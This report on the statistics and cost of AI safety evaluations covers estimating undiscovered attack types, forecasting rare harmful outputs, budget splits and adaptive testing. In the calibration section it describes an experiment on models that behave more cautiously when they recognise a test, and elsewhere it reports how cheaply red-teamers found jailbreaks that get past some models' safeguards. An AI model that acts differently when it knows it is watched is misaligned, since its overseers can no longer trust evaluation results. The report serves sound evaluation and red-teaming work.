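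Learning can also make discovery more likely than the estimates suggest. A fuzzer that builds new inputs from earlier discoveries becomes better at reaching new behaviour. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for an unchanging source of inputs therefore substantially underestimate the remaining risk. The same could happen when a person works out why an attack succeeded and tries a variation.

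A deliberate search through a list, like AutoPI's, also breaks the assumption, because the order of the list determines which types appear first. Competition logs contain copied attacks. If one contestant finds a method and 50 others copy it, the log has 51 successes but only one independent discovery. Counting each type once per contestant would remove each contestant's repeats but not the copies. Counting independent discoveries is better if the evaluator can trace who copied whom.

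Removing duplicates before counting also distorts the estimates, because they depend on how often each type of failure recurs. A filter that keeps one example of each type makes every type look rare. The evaluator should therefore record the number of independent discoveries of each type before deleting duplicates.

The answer also depends on how the types are defined. AutoPI's successes covered all six broad classes in its list, 31 of the 34 techniques and 78 of the 132 finer subdivisions, so the same search can look complete or little more than half complete, depending on the level counted. Coverage of any list also can't measure how many methods the list leaves out.

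Splitting a type can greatly change the estimates even though the attacks stay the same. In the example with 60 types, suppose an analyst decides that one type with 30 successes is 30 types with one success each. The number of types seen once rises from 12 to 42, the chance of a new type rises from 1.2% to 4.2%, and Chao's estimate rises from 69 to about 199.

Labelling errors can have a similar effect. If ten of the 1,000 successes are each wrongly put in a category of their own, the number of types seen once nearly doubles. Damianakis and Psounis counted a technique only when a language model found it in at least two of three separate readings, which should reduce such errors. An evaluator can also repeat the estimates with broader and narrower types, and with attacks from different generators, to see how much the result depends on those choices.

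### Forecasting a known but rare failure

An evaluator may instead have a specific failure in mind and want to know whether it will appear when a model has many more users. The zero-failure bound described earlier uses only whether each prompt passed or failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base their forecasts on how close each prompt comes to causing a failure.

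They estimate the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, either from the model's own output probabilities or by sampling many responses. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a larger set of prompts is more likely to include one with a high probability. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability to expect among *n* prompts, $p_n$, often follows a simple rule:

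$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

They fit the constants *C* and *k* to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test, then use the curve to predict the result for a larger set. Suppose the fitted curve gives a highest probability of 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. The value of $-\ln p_n$ has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase gives:

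| Prompts | Highest expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

A model can be risky even if no single prompt is likely to make it fail, because small chances of failure add up over many prompts, just as they do over repeated attempts. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 86%.

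Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but understates the chance of any harmful answer. A smaller and more realistic test sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases in that test, the method correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50%.

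These results give only limited support for forecasts about real use. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones, while a popular model may receive billions of prompts. The small and large sets also came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt. Because the fit depends on only ten prompts, one unusual prompt can shift the forecast considerably. Researchers must also define the failure in advance, so the method cannot reveal a kind of failure nobody has thought to measure.

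Forecasting a failure also doesn't produce examples of it to study or train on. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for efficiently finding realistic and varied examples of rare behaviours. None of the earlier training methods it tests beats a simple baseline that samples the original model until it has enough examples of the behaviour, then trains a copy of the model on them.

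## How should a limited evaluation budget be divided?

An evaluator testing chat models should usually spend most of the money on new requests, because responses are cheap. The number of runs matters much more when testing agents, because a single run can cost a dollar or more. The best division also depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate a failure rate, rank models or find new failures.

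### What an evaluation costs

The total has four parts: writing and reviewing prompts, model responses, judging, and human checks of the judge. For *k* requests in *m* wordings each, run *R* times on each of *M* models,

$$\text{cost} = k(q + mw) + kmRM\,r + kmRM\,j + Hh$$

Here *q* is the cost of writing and reviewing a request, *w* is the cost of preparing one wording, *r* is the cost of a response, and *j* is the cost of a verdict. People check *H* of the responses at a cost of *h* each.

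With invented prices, testing ten models once on 100 requests in five wordings costs $2,750.

| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 × $20 | $2,000 |
| Wordings | 500 × $0.10 | $50 |
| Responses | 5,000 × $0.03 | $150 |
| Judging | 5,000 × $0.01 | $50 |
| Human checks | 200 × $2.50 | $500 |

The $20 is a plausible price for human writing. The specialists hired for *Render Before Reading* cost about $7 per attack submitted and $52 per attack that worked.

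The proportions are reversed in *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities. A language model writes each task for about $0.64, not counting any human review. Running 353 tasks once on nine models in two agent setups costs an estimated $5,000, or about $0.79 per attempt. Running a task on all 18 combinations of model and setup therefore costs about 22 times as much as writing it.

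Other agent evaluations vary widely in cost. *Risky-Bench* (2026) uses about 1,000 runs per agent to test the safety of everyday assistants. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026) tests the safety of coding agents on 212 tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) measures ability rather than safety on long AI research and development tasks.

| Evaluation | Cost of one run |
|---|---|
| *Risky-Bench* | $0.03 to $1.05, depending on the model |
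| *SecProbe* | about $0.79 |
| *V$^3$AST-Bench* | capped at $1.50 per user turn in one setup |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | $3.90 (LongCat-2.0) to $89.90 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

The *Risky-Bench* range comes from multiplying the paper's token counts by its prices, which gives $1,050 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $875 for GPT-4.1. The paper lists only $500 and $400. An evaluator planning a budget should do this multiplication and then check the result against a small trial.

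*V$^3$AST-Bench* needs eight runs per task for each model and setup. Four test safety, and the other four use a matching task to check that the agent can do the work. A task counts towards the safety score only if all four capability runs succeed, so an evaluator could save money by doing those runs first and dropping the task at the first failure. The benchmark also schedules one repetition of every task before starting the next repetition, so if the money ran out partway, the evaluator would lose some repeats but no whole tasks.

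#### Judges and human checks

*Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) describes a tool that proposes the cheapest judging method that fits the output. It proposes a program when the possible outputs are limited, and a language model with a list of checkable criteria when they are not. The judge should not be the model under test.

A cheaper judge can make an evaluation more expensive if it makes more errors. As calculated earlier, randomly reversing 10% of verdicts cuts an item's information by 36% at its midpoint and by more everywhere else, so the evaluator needs at least 56% more items to rank models equally well. In the example above, a free judge with that error rate would save $0.01 of the $0.04 spent on each response and verdict. But with 56% more responses at $0.03 each, the evaluator would spend about $0.047 for every $0.04 in the original budget, even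 before paying for more prompts.

Human checks can be fairly small if the evaluator chooses the responses well. For *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents spend a limited budget, one person relabelled 96 responses, drawn evenly from the judge's positive and negative verdicts. Suppose a safety judge marks 50 of 1,000 responses unsafe, and a person reads 48 from each group. The person overturns 12 of the unsafe verdicts and one of the safe ones. The corrected failure rate is

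$$0.05 \times \frac{36}{48} + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{48} = 5.7\%$$

The one missed failure adds two percentage points because the safe group is so large. An evaluator who wants an accurate failure rate should therefore spend more of their reading time on responses the judge marked safe.

### New requests or more wordings?

Let $c_1$ be the cost of a new request and $c_2$ the cost of each wording, including its responses and verdicts. In the example, $c_1$ is $20, and $c_2$ is $0.10 plus ten responses and verdicts at $0.04, or $0.50. A budget of *C* then pays for $k = C/(c_1 + mc_2)$ requests. Putting this into the earlier formula for the variance of a failure rate, where ρ is the correlation between wordings of a request, gives

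$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{C}\,(c_1 + mc_2)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

More wordings make the first bracket larger and the second smaller. The product is smallest when

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

This is a standard result in survey sampling, where researchers must similarly choose between visiting more towns and interviewing more people in each. With ρ = 0.6, the formula gives $\sqrt{40 \times 0.667}$, or about five wordings. The table shows what $10,000 would buy at these prices.

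| Wordings per request | Requests | Prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 488 | 488 | 488 |
| 2 | 476 | 952 | 595 |
| 5 | 444 | 2,222 | 654 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 625 |
| 50 | 222 | 11,111 | 365 |

Anything from two to ten wordings comes within about 10% of the best result, so the evaluator needs only a rough value for ρ. The best number would be ten if ρ were 0.28, as in the mathematics problems that Miller studied in ten languages, and two if ρ were 0.9. Using five in either case would raise the variance by less than 10%.

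The best number of wordings per request also depends on how many models will be tested. If the evaluator plans to test 100 models instead of ten, each wording costs $4.10 and the best number falls to about two. A benchmark for wide use should therefore have more requests and fewer wordings of each than a test for a single model.

At *SecProbe*'s prices, a new version of an existing task costs nearly as much as a new task, because both need 18 runs, so one version of each task is best for any ρ above about 0.04. If human review added $20 per task, one version would still be best at ρ = 0.6. But this assumes that the new tasks really are different, and a language model that writes tasks for $0.64 may repeat itself. The evaluator should spend a little on checking for duplicates before paying for the runs.

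The formula is for estimating a failure rate across requests. Someone looking for individual failures instead may reasonably write 50 wordings of one very dangerous request, since a single wording that works would matter.

### When does calibration pay for itself?

Calibrating AIR-Bench on 82 models and 5,694 items takes about 467,000 responses. The six-item adaptive test then saves 5,688 responses per model. If an evaluator collects the calibration responses only for calibration, the test has to be used on about 82 more models to save as many responses as calibration took, much as in the earlier HarmBench example. Spagliardi and colleagues held ten models out of each calibration, so 72 models may be enough to calibrate the test, and about 72 later ones enough to make up for the responses used.

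For a benchmark of *N* items, *M* calibration models and a short test of *s* items, the break-even point is

$$\frac{MN}{N-s}$$

This is close to *M* when the short test is much shorter than the benchmark. It does not depend on the price of a response, although more expensive responses raise both the initial cost and the eventual saving.

However, the evaluator could instead test each model on a random sample of the benchmark, which needs no calibration. On AIR-Bench, 38 random items gave a rank correlation of 0.93, slightly better than the 0.91 from six adaptive items. Adaptive testing therefore saves at most 32 responses per model over random sampling, and the evaluator would need to test over 12,800 models to make up for the responses used in calibrating on 72. The case for adaptive testing is stronger on Anthropic Red Team, where 51 adaptive items gave 0.91 and 260 random ones gave 0.96,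 but the saving is still at most 209 responses per model and the break-even point is at least 320 models.

An evaluator who only wants to rank models should therefore rarely collect responses just for calibration. If the responses already exist, the saving starts with the first new model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their calibration for others to use. An evaluator who needed full scores for the first 72 models anyway can also calibrate with little extra work.

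Keeping a calibration current reduces the saving. If the evaluator runs one in ten new models on all 5,694 items to check the parameters, the average rises to about 575 items per model and the saving falls from 99.9% to 90%.

A calibration can also help detect a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, this instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. Item parameters helped identify these runs, because the models passed hard items while failing easier ones. The check detected 90% of the runs limited to the weakest category and 97% of those that depended on a phrase, but it also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

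When the instruction applied to every item, that check caught only 35% of runs. Comparing a 40-item ability estimate with the model's earlier one caught 84%. The models in these tests were following an instruction, and a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch. Still, an auditor who tests models through their developers' services might pay for a calibration just to make this comparison.

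### Fixed prompts or an active search?

A fixed set of prompts gives a failure rate, with a known margin of error, that the evaluator can compare across models and over time. An active search, in which people or programs keep trying new attacks, can find weaknesses that the fixed set doesn't cover and gives developers examples to use in fixing them. But its success rate depends on the searcher's skill and persistence, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

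Cost is a better measure of a search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to defeat a model's safeguards reliably. "Reliably" means that one attack works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts in total on four models.

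Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in the cyber domain cost $24, and finding one that worked in every domain tested cost $58. The cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro was also less than $300. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

These figures are for an attacker with little expertise. FAR.AI says expertise increased the number of such attacks about tenfold for some models. It also deliberately left some attacks out of the test, and it does not treat a high cost as proof of security. But it used the same attacks under the same conditions for all four models, so the comparison is fairer than one between searches by different teams.

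Searches cost more for strong models than for weak ones. If every dollar spent has the same small chance of finding an attack, spending *B* dollars without finding one rules out an average cost per attack below about *B*/3, at 95% confidence. Showing that the average cost is at least $10,000 would therefore take about $30,000 of unsuccessful searching. Even a search of that size may provide little evidence about other methods if it keeps repeating one.

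The attacks found in a search also make a biased test for comparing models. Martin warns that if cases are chosen because today's model fails them, the test measures that model's weaknesses. Suppose models A and B each fail 5% of a large pool of prompts. An evaluator searches the pool for 100 prompts that A fails and gives them to B, which fails 30. A now appears to fail 100% of the time and B 30%, although they fail equally often across the pool. Martin suggests picking cases that a person judged hard, and being able to say why they are hard before including them.

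Automation may shift more of the budget towards searching. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method for finding attacks on its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to match or exceed the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. The company says it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Its criterion was whether the internal findings were more substantial in aggregate. Applying this criterion takes judgement, but it is more useful than counting successes, because repeated attacks would inflate the count.

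### A schedule for developing one model

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* lists three decisions that safety tests inform: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on. A score on a fixed prompt set helps mainly with the first. The other two also require examples of how the model fails, so part of the budget should go to new tasks and searching for failures.

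One way to divide the budget is to run a short test at each checkpoint (a saved version of the model during training), run the full set before release, and spend the rest on new material. The table shows how $10,000 could be split this way for an agent with a set of 400 tasks, using an invented price of $1 per run, including judging.

| Stage | What the developer pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 checkpoints | 50 severe tasks and 50 random others, once each | $2,000 |
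| Before release | all 400 tasks, four times each | $1,600 |
| Human checks | 200 responses at $5 | $1,000 |
| New material | new tasks and active search | $5,400 |

Running all 400 tasks at every checkpoint would cost $8,000. After paying for the release test, the developer would have $400 left for human checks and nothing for new tasks. For chat prompts at $0.04 each, the same 20 full tests would cost $320, so a shorter test would hardly be worth the effort.

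The short test can detect large changes. With 50 random tasks, a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 30% would probably show, but a rise from 10% to 12% would not.

Short-test scores also become misleading if the developer uses them to choose a checkpoint. Suppose all 20 checkpoints have a true failure rate of 10%, and each gets a different random sample of 50 tasks. The lowest measured rate would average about 3%. Giving every checkpoint the same 50 random tasks reduces this noise, but the developer may then tune the model to them. It also leaves 300 tasks unused until release, when the developer can test the chosen model on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Martin likewise recommends a separate set of examples to catch this kind of overfitting.

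### Where the published advice differs

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues want short tests run throughout development, not only before release. They suggest using them to compare training methods, monitor checkpoints and detect changes after fine-tuning, compression or a new system prompt. They aim to make frequent testing affordable, including for small laboratories and independent auditors.

Their own results suggest that checkpoints will be among the hardest models to tell apart. A 40-item test distinguished 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of the eight benchmarks, but 24 of the 41 pairs it could not separate were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer.

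Spagliardi and colleagues mainly want to rank many models on one benchmark. They recommend adaptive tests when efficiency and accurate ranking matter most, and a static subset when comparability and simplicity do. For a one-off evaluation or a small benchmark, they recommend running the full set. Since a developer compares checkpoints, a static subset fits their advice for the first stage of the schedule. They would spend the savings on more benchmarks, while in the schedule above the savings go to new tasks and searching. More benchmarks are a good choice if they cover different behaviour, but a third test of refusals may add less than spending a few hundred dollars on searching would.

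Evaluations can also be used to catch dangerous systems. For this purpose, Anthropic's article on third-party testing proposes a fast, broad automated test that errs towards false alarms, followed by a more thorough test, probably led by human experts, if the first finds potential problems. The usual way of choosing items for ranking models conflicts with this approach because it drops items that every existing model passes. For a first test meant to miss as little as possible, broad coverage and a fixed set of severe items are more important than an accurate ranking.

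The proposal also runs the thorough test only on systems that fail the first stage, whereas the schedule above runs the full set before every release. This saves money when most systems pass the first stage. But if the first stage misses 20% of dangerous systems, the second stage never tests them. A developer with only a few releases a year can probably afford the full test each time, while a regulator screening hundreds of systems may have to accept the risk.

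Martin's advice on difficulty conflicts with keeping severe items that every model passes. Martin tells developers who want to improve an application that the best model should score well below 100%, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a change helped. That is sensible for measuring progress, but a release test also has to confirm that the model still refuses the most dangerous requests, and developers hope for a perfect score on those items. The severe items should be scored separately, because adding many items that every model passes would hide the changes Martin wants to measure.
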